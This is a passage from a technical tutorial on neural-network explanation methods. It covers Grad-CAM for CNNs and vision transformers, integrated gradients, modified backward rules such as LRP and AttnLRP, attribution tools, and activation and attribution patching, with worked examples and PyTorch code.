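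In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet on images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. People can apparently tell the better network from such pictures. But this may be because the better network produces neater pictures, in which case the ratings would not be evidence that the pictures reveal how it works.

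The closest thing to a test of faithfulness compared the heatmaps with occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and measures the change in the score. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Both Grad-CAM methods did better than guided backpropagation, but their correlations still leave most of the ranking unexplained. Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion, because covering a patch creates an image unlike those the network trained on.

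The most persuasive result is a small case study in which Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses. Its accuracy on new images was 82 per cent. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, which suggested the hypothesis that the network was using gender. The training images supported this hypothesis, since 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The researchers then balanced the training set without enlarging it and retrained the network. Accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90 per cent, which was further evidence for the hypothesis.

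### Choosing the layer

Heatmaps for convolutional networks usually use the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues expected this layer to offer the best compromise, because later layers represent larger visual concepts but the fully connected layers lose the spatial layout. Their maps for "tiger cat" became steadily worse at locating the cat as they moved to earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, most neighbouring layers gave similar maps, but the maps changed more where the output dimensions changed.

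Averaging probably accounts for some of the decline. An early channel may respond to vertical edges anywhere in the picture. An edge on the cat supports the class and an edge on the furniture doesn't, so a single weight for the whole channel fits neither. The elementwise product avoids this problem, but it has no guarantee at an early layer, and its maps tend to become noisy like the input-gradient map.

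Late layers produce coarse heatmaps. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A standard ResNet ends with a 7 by 7 grid, whose cells each cover 32 by 32 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles, and suspected that the coarse grid was the reason. Enlarging a map by interpolation smooths its outlines but adds no information to the original 196 or 49 numbers.

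Each cell also depends on more of the image than the square beneath it, because every convolution mixes neighbouring positions. After dozens of layers, a cell can depend on most of the image. Even HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells of the feature map, not the pixels under them. These heatmaps support a claim such as "the evidence came from around the animal's head" much better than "the evidence came from the ear".

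### Adapting Grad-CAM to vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats each one as a token. ViT-B/16, a standard model, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 14 by 14 patches and adds a class token, whose final vector goes to the classifier. Each layer therefore outputs a list of 197 vectors of 768 numbers each, instead of a grid.

To apply Grad-CAM, the user removes the class token and puts the other 196 vectors back in the order of their patches. Each of the 768 coordinates then plays the part of a channel with a 14 by 14 map. In PyTorch, the conversion is

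```python
grid = tokens[:, 1:].reshape(-1, 14, 14, 768).permute(0, 3, 1, 2)
```

and the user applies it to both the activations and the gradients. From there the steps are the same as before.

#### Where the patch gradients vanish

The usual place to record activations and gradients is a normalisation layer near the end of the model, but it must come before the final attention step. The classifier uses only the class token, and patch vectors cannot affect that token after the final attention step, so their gradients there are exactly zero. Gildenblat (2021), in *PyTorch library for CAM methods*, therefore recommends `blocks[-1].norm1`, the normalisation layer just before the final attention step. MMPretrain's *cam visualization* suggests the same layer for a twelve-layer model, where it is called `backbone.layers.11.ln1`.

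Published work varies in where it records. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) records at `layernorm_after` in the last block and describes this as common practice. The name matches the Hugging Face library, where this normalisation comes after the block's attention. If the classifier uses only the class token, the patch vectors at that point can no longer influence the prediction, so their gradients are zero. A map made there can still show colours if the channel weights include the class token's gradient, but it highlights patches whose vectors resemble class-token values that would raise the class score. Printing the largest patch gradient before making the map is a quick check for this problem.

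Swin, another vision transformer, averages all its patches at the end instead of using a class token. Its final normalisation layer is therefore a valid recording point, and MMPretrain suggests it.

#### More than a hundred possible maps

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the choices in making a heatmap for a vision transformer. In each layer, a user can record at several points, such as the normalised tokens, the attention weights, the attention output or the MLP output. The channel weights can come from the average gradient of the patches or from the class token's gradient. With twelve layers, six recording points per layer and two kinds of weights, ViT-B/16 has 144 possible maps for one prediction.

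Wall and colleagues computed these maps for a photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some maps concentrated on the dog, some on the background, and some looked almost like the reverse of others. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer, where maps weighted by patch gradients could be nearly blank. One photograph can't show which map is best, and Wall and colleagues don't claim it does. An author who tries several maps and publishes the most convincing one may be selecting for appearance.

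Few papers provide enough detail to rule this out. Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM or other methods designed for convolutional networks, and only 26 justified the adaptation or explicitly used an earlier one. To make a map reproducible, an author needs to report the layer and exact recording point, the score differentiated, how the class token was treated, how gradients were turned into weights and, for attention weights, how the heads were combined.

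In some models that process images and text together, text tokens draw on image tokens through cross-attention, whose weights form a table with one row per text token and one column per patch. Weighting a row by its gradients gives a heatmap for a single word. The cross-attention output can't be mapped back onto the image because it has one vector per text token and no patch positions.

### Integrated gradients at a layer

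All the maps so far use the gradient at a single point. As in the earlier sigmoid example, this gradient can be close to zero even for a feature that the prediction depended on, a problem known as saturation.

Suppose a feature map has two cells with activations 4 and 1, and the rest of the network computes y = min(a₁, 2) + 0.5a₂. The output is 2.5. The first term stops rising at 2, so the gradients are (0, 0.5). Multiplying each activation by its gradient also gives (0, 0.5), so the first cell is dark in the heatmap, even though setting it to zero would lower the output from 2.5 to 0.5.

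Integrated gradients, the path method that Nguyen applied to prompts, avoids this. For images, as Cedro and Chlebus explain, the path is usually a straight line that starts from a black image. The layer-level version follows such a line through the activations instead of the pixels. If a′ is the layer's activation for the baseline and a is its activation for the image, the score of unit i is

(aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × the average of ∂y/∂aᵢ over points on the line from a′ to a.

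In the example, with a baseline of zero and four evenly spaced points, a₁ takes the values 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Its gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5, so its score is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The second cell has a gradient of 0.5 throughout and scores 0.5. The first cell is now the brightest, and the scores sum to 2.5, the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. With enough points, the scores always sum to this difference, so a mismatch means that the calculation needs more points. To make a heatmap, the user adds up the scores across channels at each position and enlarges the result as in Grad-CAM.

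The method requires one forward and one backward pass through the later layers for each point on the path, typically 20 to 200 points. It also needs a baseline, and different baselines give different maps. A unit whose activation is the same for the baseline and the image scores zero, even if the network relies on it heavily. Activations partway along the path may be ones that no real image produces, so the gradients there may reflect behaviour that never occurs in use.

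For the logit of a standard ResNet, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same map as HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer, because everything after that layer is linear and the gradient is constant along the integration path. The method is useful at earlier layers, in networks that end with several fully connected layers, and when the score is a probability. But saturation that affects the whole score equally, such as from a single sigmoid at the output, shrinks every cell by the same factor, so the rescaled heatmap looks the same with or without integrated gradients.

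### Tools

Besides Captum, the main PyTorch library for making these maps is pytorch-grad-cam, which is specific to images. According to its package listing, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, it supports convolutional networks and vision transformers, and works for classification, object detection and segmentation.

| Tool | What it records | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, `Saliency` | The gradient of the score with respect to each pixel | It returns absolute values by default |
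| Captum, `LayerGradCam` | One layer's activations and gradients | It keeps negative values by default and treats the second dimension as channels |
| Captum, `LayerIntegratedGradients` | Gradients at points between the layer's baseline and actual activations | The baseline and the number of points |
| pytorch-grad-cam | Activations and gradients at one or more target layers | Transformers need a reshape function |
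| MMPretrain | The same, for models in its own collection | Transformers need the `--vit-like` option |

Captum's default would give [[2, 0], [0, −2]] in the first worked example, where the original method gives [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. Transformer activations hold the tokens in their second dimension, so unless the user first converts them to a grid, `LayerGradCam` averages over the wrong numbers and returns no usable map.

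In AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images that adapts pytorch-grad-cam, a class named `ActivationsAndGradients` takes a model, a list of target layers and a reshape function, and stores activations and gradients in separate lists. The reshape function depends on the model. The example for the CvT model in *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* drops the first token before restoring the grid, which would be wrong for a model without a class token.

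MMPretrain also offers two options for reducing noise in a map. `--aug-smooth` averages the maps from several altered copies of the image, and `--eigen-smooth` keeps only the main pattern shared by the weighted channels. `--eigen-smooth` can also remove a weaker region that contributed to the score, so it is worth comparing the smoothed map with the plain one before publishing it.

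## Explanations that change the rules of the backward pass

Most of the heatmaps described so far use ordinary derivatives. Other methods replace the derivative partway through the backward pass with a signal calculated by a different rule. The forward pass stays the same, so the prediction does too, but the values that reach the input or a hidden layer are no longer gradients.

One reason to change the backward pass is that ordinary gradients can be noisy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (Satkiewicz, 2025) points out that a ReLU unit barely above zero passes back its full signal. Two nearly identical images can activate slightly different units and have almost the same score but very different gradients. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) attributes the noisy maps from gradient times activation in deep models to this effect, known as gradient shattering.

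Saturation is another reason to change the backward rules. When the three-unit network ended in a sigmoid, its output was 0.993, but the products of activation and gradient summed to only 0.033. Normalisation layers can make the products sum to zero. Getting shares that add up to the score therefore requires a rule other than the derivative.

### Substituting the signal

PyTorch lets a full backward hook return a new gradient, which then replaces the original for all earlier layers. This is enough to implement guided backpropagation, which follows the ordinary backward pass but also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU.

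```python
def guided(module, grad_input, grad_output):
    return (grad_input[0].clamp(min=0),)

x = torch.tensor([[1., 2.]], requires_grad=True)
handle = model[1].register_full_backward_hook(guided)
try:
    model(x)[0, 0].backward()
finally:
    handle.remove()

print(x.grad)    # (2, 2) instead of (3, 1)
```

In the three-unit network, the ordinary gradient is (2, −1, 0) after it passes back through the ReLU. Guided backpropagation changes it to (2, 0, 0), so the inputs receive (2, 2).

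The second class, with the logit r = 2a₁ − 3a₂, has an input gradient of (5, −1), but guided backpropagation gives (2, 2) for this class as well. The classes differ in how strongly unit 2 counts against them, and the method discards that information. This may be why people in the Grad-CAM study did no better than guessing when asked which of two objects a guided backpropagation picture represented.

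A custom autograd function or a stop-gradient can replace a hook. The custom function lets the user write the forward and backward computations separately. The stop-gradient, `detach()` in PyTorch, makes the backward pass treat part of a formula as constant.

With any of these methods, the logits should match those of the unmodified model, but the small-change test will fail because the recorded numbers no longer describe how the output responds to a small change. It is best to run that test on ordinary gradients before changing the backward rules.

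### Softening the ReLU gates

Satkiewicz's method, excitation pullbacks, is meant to reduce the noise from barely active units. In the backward pass, it replaces the ReLU's slope of 1 or 0 with sigmoid(z / 0.3), where z is the pre-activation.

```python
class SoftGateReLU(torch.autograd.Function):
    @staticmethod
    def forward(ctx, z):
        ctx.save_for_backward(z)
        return z.relu()

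    @staticmethod
    def backward(ctx, grad):
        (z,) = ctx.saved_tensors
        return grad * torch.sigmoid(z / 0.3)
```

A unit with a pre-activation of 0.03 now passes back about half its signal instead of all of it, and a unit just below zero passes back nearly half instead of none. In the three-unit network, where no unit is close to zero, the gates are 1.00, 0.97 and 0.03. The inputs receive (3.10, 0.90), which is close to the true gradient of (3, 1).

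Satkiewicz tried the method on three image classifiers, ResNet50, VGG11 and DenseNet121, and made a similar change to their max-pooling layers. The ordinary gradients looked like noise, while the pullbacks showed recognisable features of the chosen class. Moving an image a few steps along the pullback also added visible features of that class. Replacing the constant 0.3 with any value between about 0.15 and 0.5 gave similar-looking results.

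Recognisable pictures are not evidence that the network used the features they show. To argue that it did, Satkiewicz relies on a hypothesis that the routes signals take through the network largely settle early in training, and that the soft gates recover them. If so, the pullback would approximate the gradient of a simpler model that makes most of the network's decisions. Satkiewicz calls the work preliminary and partly speculative. Good pictures were harder to get from a newer set of ResNet50 weights, and the method is untested on attention. Scoring the classes with pullbacks could also give a different prediction from the network's own, and the picture would then explain a decision the network didn't make.

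### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, gave the hidden units of the three-unit network relevances of (6, −1, 0). The next step divides these amounts between the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, in proportion to what each contributed to the unit's sum:

- Unit 1 computed 1 + 2 = 3, so a third of its relevance of 6 goes to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, which gives 2 and 4.
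- Unit 2 computed −1 + 2 = 1, so its relevance of −1 gives x₁ a share of −1 × −1 = 1 and x₂ a share of 2 × −1 = −2.
- Unit 3 has no relevance to divide.

The totals are 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, the same as input times gradient gives. LRP and input times gradient always agree if the network contains only weighted sums and ReLUs, every layer uses LRP's basic rule, and the stabilising constant ε is negligible.

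#### How the choice of rule changes the ranking

Suppose the first layer instead passes relevance back only along positive weights. Unit 1 has two positive weights, so its division stays the same. Unit 2 has a positive weight only from x₂, which receives the whole −1. The totals become 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, so x₂ is now the more important input.

Both results sum to 5, so the sum can't show which rule is better. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, while setting x₂ to zero raises it by 1. By that test, the basic rule ranks the inputs correctly and the positive-weights rule doesn't, though both wrongly show x₂ as supporting the prediction.

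The gamma rule is a compromise between the two. It adds γ times the positive part of each weight, so that the contribution of input i to unit j becomes

xᵢ × (wⱼᵢ + γ × wⱼᵢ⁺),

where wⱼᵢ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. It then divides the relevance in proportion to these new contributions. With γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-weights rule. In the example, the two inputs tie at 2.5 when γ = 0.5, and any larger value puts x₂ first.

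Favouring positive contributions helps when large contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 100 and −99 to a unit with a relevance of 1, the basic rule assigns them relevance shares of 100 and −99, and a small change in either input would change these shares greatly. The epsilon rule adds a constant to the divisor. With ε = 1, the shares shrink to 50 and −49.5, but they sum to only 0.5 because ε absorbs half the relevance. The gamma rule with γ = 1 gives much smaller shares, 1.98 and −0.98, which still sum to 1.

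Users can use different rules for different layers. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), such combinations have been more faithful in experiments than any single rule. They also add more settings, so a published map needs to come with the rule and constants for every layer.

#### What conservation guarantees

Conservation means that the relevance in every layer sums to the same total. Biases complicate this, because a bias contributes to a unit's sum without belonging to any input. LRP usually assigns the bias a share of the relevance, and that share never reaches the input. Achtibat and colleagues still count it as preserved, because a bias can be treated as an extra unit with an activation of 1. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing an implementation by setting all the biases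 to zero and checking that the input relevances sum to the logit.

A map can pass this test and still assign a score to an input that has no effect. Suppose one hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₂, and the output is the first minus the second, which always equals x₁. For inputs (1, 2), the basic rule correctly gives (1, 0). The positive-weights rule leaves out the second unit's negative connection to the output and gives (0.33, 0.67), so two thirds of the score goes to x₂, which has no effect on the output.

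Positive-weights rules can also hide the difference between classes, as guided backpropagation does. If both layers of the three-unit network use such a rule, the inputs receive (1.67, 3.33) for the predicted class and (1, 2) for the second class. After rescaling, the heatmaps are identical. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) reports this problem in VGG-16. Every rule tested except the basic one ranked the pixels almost the same way for the predicted class and the runner-up, because the choice of class affected only the output layer.

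LRP solves some kinds of saturation but not others. For a function with one input and one output, such as a sigmoid, LRP normally passes the relevance through unchanged. In the sigmoid example, this passes back the full 0.993 and gives the hidden units relevances of (1.19, −0.20, 0). But a ReLU network can also saturate by switching units off. For example, it can compute min(a, 2) as 2 − ReLU(2 − a). When a is 4, the ReLU is off and all the relevance goes to the bias, so a gets zero relevance, just as it gets zero gradient.

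### Rules for transformers

Transformers multiply activations together and normalise them, and the basic LRP rule covers neither operation. AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues, adds rules for both. Arras and colleagues showed that ordinary backpropagation can apply these rules if stop-gradients are added to the forward pass. The user then multiplies each activation by its modified gradient to get its relevance.

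```python
# RMS normalisation: treat the divisor as constant
out = x / (x.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps).sqrt().detach()

# SiLU activation: pass relevance straight through
out = z * torch.sigmoid(z).detach()

# Product of two activations: half the relevance to each
out = 0.5 * (a * b) + (0.5 * (a * b)).detach()
```

Each line gives the same forward result as the ordinary operation.

#### Normalisation and gated MLPs

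According to Achtibat and colleagues, if the divisor in a normalisation layer were not treated as a constant, a bias-like remainder would absorb more than 99 per cent of the layer's relevance at typical settings.

SiLU, a common activation function in language models, multiplies z by sigmoid(z). At z = 1 its output is 0.73 but its slope is 0.93, so input times gradient would pass back more than the unit's output. The code above replaces the slope with the output divided by the input, which is 0.73. LXT's *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?* derives the same substitution and implements it with a custom autograd function.

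Many language models use gated MLPs, in which one branch goes through SiLU and then multiplies the other as a gate. Ordinary gradient-times-activation credits the full product to each branch and so counts it twice. AttnLRP gives each branch half, then passes the gate's half back through the SiLU unchanged. The final weighted sum uses the epsilon rule.

#### Attention

An attention head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of a query vector and that token's key vector. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head uses them to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. Relevance can therefore flow back through the values or the weights.

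An earlier method, conservative propagation (CP-LRP), treats the attention weights as constants and sends everything through the values. AttnLRP gives half to the values and half to the weights. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax, using the rule

Rᵢ = zᵢ × (R′ᵢ − sᵢ × Σ R′ⱼ),

where zᵢ is the attention score of token i, sᵢ is its attention weight and R′ᵢ is the relevance that reached that weight. This is gradient times activation for the softmax. The relevance that reaches each score is finally divided equally between the query and the key.

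If an attention head gives two tokens scores of 1.10 and 0, their softmax weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With scalar values of 4 and 0, the output is 3. Starting with a relevance of 3 at the output, CP-LRP assigns all of it to the first token's value, while AttnLRP assigns 1.5 to that value and 1.5 to the first attention weight. AttnLRP's softmax rule then passes 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41 from the weight to the first score and nothing to the second, so the remaining 1.09 is lost.

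Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss of relevance by comparing it to a bias. When all its inputs are zero, softmax still gives every token an equal weight, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. They argue that earlier rules forcing the relevance to add up at the softmax were often numerically unstable.

AttnLRP has the advantage that relevance can reach the queries and keys. A word might matter because it directs attention to another word, even if it adds little through its own value vector. CP-LRP gives the word no credit for this within the attention head.

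#### How well the rules perform

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on LLaMA 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and vision transformers by removing inputs in order of relevance. They report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the gradient, attention and perturbation methods they compared it with. They used the epsilon rule for language models, but the maps for vision transformers were visibly noisy, so they needed the gamma rule in the linear layers of those models.

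AttnLRP also gives a relevance score to every internal unit. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find units that contributed to a language model's answer "Arctic". They changed the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching off the relevant unit and activating others. This intervention is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap, but it is only one example.

Arras and colleagues ran a broader comparison on a grammar task with about 29,000 sentences. They explained the difference between the logits of a verb's singular and plural forms, and checked whether either of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject.

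| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Input times gradient | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit divides the logit among tokens using a second, specially designed forward pass. It did best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP was clearly the best on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking differed between models. Input times gradient did no better than chance on GPT-2, so changing the backward pass clearly helped on this task.

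The test assumes that the model used the subject to choose the verb's form. This is reasonable because it includes only correct predictions, but a model can sometimes get the right form from another noun, and a faithful map would then score lower.

### Zennit, LXT and DynamicLRP

Zennit lets the user choose an LRP rule for each type of layer, and uses hooks to replace the gradients with relevance during the backward pass. It suits convolutional networks well, but a new architecture may need custom rules, or changes to its modules so that Zennit can attach hooks to every operation.

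LXT applies AttnLRP to transformers. According to LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, version 2.1 supports models including LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. In its recommended mode, it replaces parts of the model's code before the user loads the model:

```python
from transformers.models.llama import modeling_llama
from lxt.efficient import monkey_patch

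monkey_patch(modeling_llama)
# Load the model and tokenise the prompt, then:
e = model.get_input_embeddings()(tokens).detach().requires_grad_()
logits = model(inputs_embeds=e, use_cache=False).logits
(logits[0, -1, i] - logits[0, -1, j]).backward()
relevance = (e * e.grad).sum(-1)
```

The last line multiplies by the activation because `e.grad` contains a modified gradient. LXT also has an older, explicit mode in which `.grad` already contains relevance, so multiplying again would give wrong scores. Arras and colleagues found that their own gradient-based version was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as this older mode. The patch changes the model's code, so it is safest to compute ordinary gradients in a separate program.

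LXT's documentation warns that attributions for Qwen 3 are skewed towards the first token, and recommends explaining a difference between two logits when using GPT-2. It also says LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use, so a company should check the terms first. Relevance patching and the R-lens build on the same kind of substitution. Relevance patching scores the internal parts of language models, and the R-lens translates activations into words.

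DynamicLRP, a program by Lee and colleagues, works on the computation graph and has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of separate rules for each architecture. Any model made of those operations can use the same rules, however its modules are arranged.

Because PyTorch doesn't save the terms of a sum a + b, DynamicLRP has to recalculate them before it can divide the relevance. It does this with what Lee and colleagues call a promise:

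1. When the program reaches the addition, it postpones the division and records which values are missing.
2. It continues through the graph towards the input until it finds an operation whose output it can recover from saved values.
3. It reruns the operations between that point and the addition to recalculate a and b.
4. It divides the relevance and applies the postponed rules to the operations it passed on the way.

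Residual connections can cause a deadlock when one branch needs a value that the program can find only by following the other. The program then temporarily ignores its usual order and continues along the branches until it finds their values.

Lee and colleagues report that DynamicLRP had rules for 99.99 per cent (all but about three) of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 architectures. This measures how widely the program works, not whether its explanations are faithful. They also report that its attributions were as good as or better than those of specialised programs on image models, including VGG-16 and a vision transformer, and on language models, including LLaMA, BERT and Flan-T5. An independent comparison would be more convincing, since DynamicLRP's rule for addition can give quite different shares from the basic rule.

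### Does the answer depend on how the model is written?

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that AttnLRP can give two different explanations of the same function. Its example is y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so y is 24. AttnLRP divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors, so the relevance each input receives depends on which multiplication comes first.

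| How the program computes y | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Change in y when the input is set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The third row follows from Achtibat and colleagues' rule for a product of N factors, which gives each factor 1/N of the relevance. The last row is the leave-one-out score, which depends only on the function, not on how the program computes it.

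Input times gradient also gives each input here a score of 24, whatever the order of multiplication. Those scores sum to 72, three times the output. AttnLRP's halving makes the scores sum to the output, 24, but they then depend on the order.

You et al. tested the objection on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It used attention without softmax, so they could multiply the queries, keys and values in either order without changing the output. The two versions had identical weights, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. The scores' correlation with the leave-one-out results was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a method can be unaffected by the order of multiplication and still be inaccurate.

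Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, so a programmer can't reorder them this way. The experiment shows that AttnLRP's scores depend partly on how the program arranges the calculation, but it doesn't show how large the problem is in an ordinary transformer.

In a separate experiment on BERT that is more relevant to everyday use, You et al. masked one token at a time and compared the change in the logit with the relevance scores. On SST, a set of short film-review excerpts, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, which has longer reviews, the figures were 0.26 and 0.25. Replacing AttnLRP's attention rule with CP-LRP's helped most in the middle and later layers, which suggests that passing relevance through softmax causes much of the error there.

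Leave-one-out can give important words scores near zero, because if two words each give enough evidence for a prediction, removing either one may change nothing. Masking a word can also produce an input unlike those the model saw in training, as You and colleagues acknowledge. When they instead removed many tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better on SST (0.83 against 0.79), while CP-LRP did better on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36). In Arras and colleagues' grammar test on BERT, AttnLRP did better than holding attention weights constant.

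Achtibat and colleagues don't appear to have replied directly. *HiLRP* (2026) later found that in vision transformers AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for CP-LRP, but that AttnLRP's rule was better at locating objects in one standard model, ViT-B. *HiLRP* uses CP-LRP by default because it aims to divide up the logit, and describes AttnLRP's result as a contrast-enhanced heuristic.

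The choice of attention rule may matter little for some models. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) replaced AttnLRP with CP-LRP's attention rule in STATE, a model of biological cells, and got nearly the same rankings, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two kinds of relevance score. Trying both rules takes only one more run of the model. If they rank some tokens in a prompt differently, deleting those tokens and measuring the change in the logit can help decide between the rules.

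## Scoring the internal parts of a language model

Gradients and relevance scores can show which words of a prompt influenced the next token. Researchers use the same recordings to find which parts of the model produced that token. These parts may be attention heads, single neurons in the MLPs, or features that a separately trained network extracts from the activations. The most direct way to score each part's contribution is to change the part and run the model again.

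### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, gave the Pythia language models the sentence "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which should end in "Jessica". In the second prompt, Ashley gives the drink instead. This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is a standard test for patching methods. The procedure has four steps:

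1. Run the second prompt and record its activations.
2. Run the first prompt and note the score, such as the difference between the logits of two names.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace one part's activation with its value from the second prompt.
4. Record the change in the score as that part's effect, then repeat step 3 for the next part.

A forward hook can make the replacement, just as it made the small change in the gradient check.

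In the three-unit network, let the first input be (1, 2), as before, and the second (2, 1). The hidden activations are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and the outputs are 5 and 10. Replacing unit 2's activation of 1 with 0 raises y from 5 to 6, and replacing unit 3's activation of 0 with 1 raises it from 5 to 9. Unit 1 has the same activation for both inputs, so patching it changes nothing. The three effects are (0, 1, 4).

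Unit 1 scores zero even though it contributes 6 to the original output. Patching explains the difference between two prompts, so the choice of the second prompt determines which parts can receive a nonzero score. For example, changing only a name can't reveal the parts that detect that the sentence needs a name.

Patching takes one run per part, so patching each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs. But Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion parts for a prompt of 1,024 tokens if every neuron at every token counts as a separate part.

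### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda, who later worked with Kramár on AtP*, proposed attribution patching in 2022 as a way to estimate all these effects at once. Let F(aᵢ) be the score as a function of part i's activation, with the rest of the first prompt's input unchanged. The true effect of patching is F(a′ᵢ) − F(aᵢ), where a′ᵢ is the activation from the second prompt. If gᵢ is the layer gradient, a first-order approximation gives

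F(a′ᵢ) ≈ F(aᵢ) + gᵢ × (a′ᵢ − aᵢ),

so the estimated effect is gᵢ × (a′ᵢ − aᵢ). For an attention head, whose output is a vector, the estimate is the sum of these products over the vector's coordinates.

The formula uses each part's activation on both prompts and its gradient on the first. Two forward passes and one backward pass give these values for every part of the model. If the second activation is set to zero, the estimate becomes −aᵢgᵢ, which is gradient times activation with the sign reversed.

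The recorder from the hook example can collect the values:

```python
handle = model[1].register_forward_hook(recorder("relu"))
try:
    model(torch.tensor([[2., 1.]]))
    other = record["relu"]["activation"]
    model(torch.tensor([[1., 2.]]))[0, 0].backward()
finally:
    handle.remove()

a, g = record["relu"]["activation"], record["relu"]["gradient"]
print((other - a) * g)    # (0, 1, 4)
```

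These estimates equal the true effects because y is a weighted sum of the three activations.

#### When the gradient misses an effect

Recording before the ReLU gives much worse estimates for the same two inputs.

| Hidden unit | Pre-activation, first and second input | Gradient | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

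Moving unit 3's pre-activation from −1 to 1 raises y by 4, but the ReLU is flat at −1, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. For unit 2, the estimate is twice the true effect because it is calculated as if y kept rising after the ReLU switched off.

For neurons, the simplest solution is to record after the activation function. Kramár and colleagues do this, and note that it doesn't change the result of exact patching but improves the estimate.

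Attention has a similar problem with its queries and keys, which go through a softmax. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by 10. The higher-scoring token gets a weight of 0.99995, and the softmax is almost flat there. If the second prompt's key changes the difference to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The gradient-based estimate of the change is only −0.0005.

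Estimates can also fail when two effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the score by 10 directly but lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −10, an error of about a tenth, the head's estimated effect is zero.

### Repairing the estimate

Researchers can use one exact patch to correct an estimate that is too high. An estimate wrongly close to zero is more serious, because they are unlikely to check that part of the model. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the estimates only to rank the parts, then patch them exactly, starting with the highest-ranked. Their improved method, AtP*, is designed to leave fewer important parts at the bottom of the ranking.

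#### AtP*

For queries and keys, AtP* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the attention example, it would use the true change of −0.88. The same idea works for unit 3, where recomputing the ReLU shows that the activation rises from 0 to 1. Multiplying this change by the gradient after the ReLU gives the correct effect of 4. Recomputing the weights for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

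AtP* deals with cancellation through a step called GradDrop, which runs an extra backward pass for each layer with the gradient through that layer's output blocked. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect of 10, so the average is no longer zero. GradDrop helps with ranking, but the average doesn't estimate the head's true effect.

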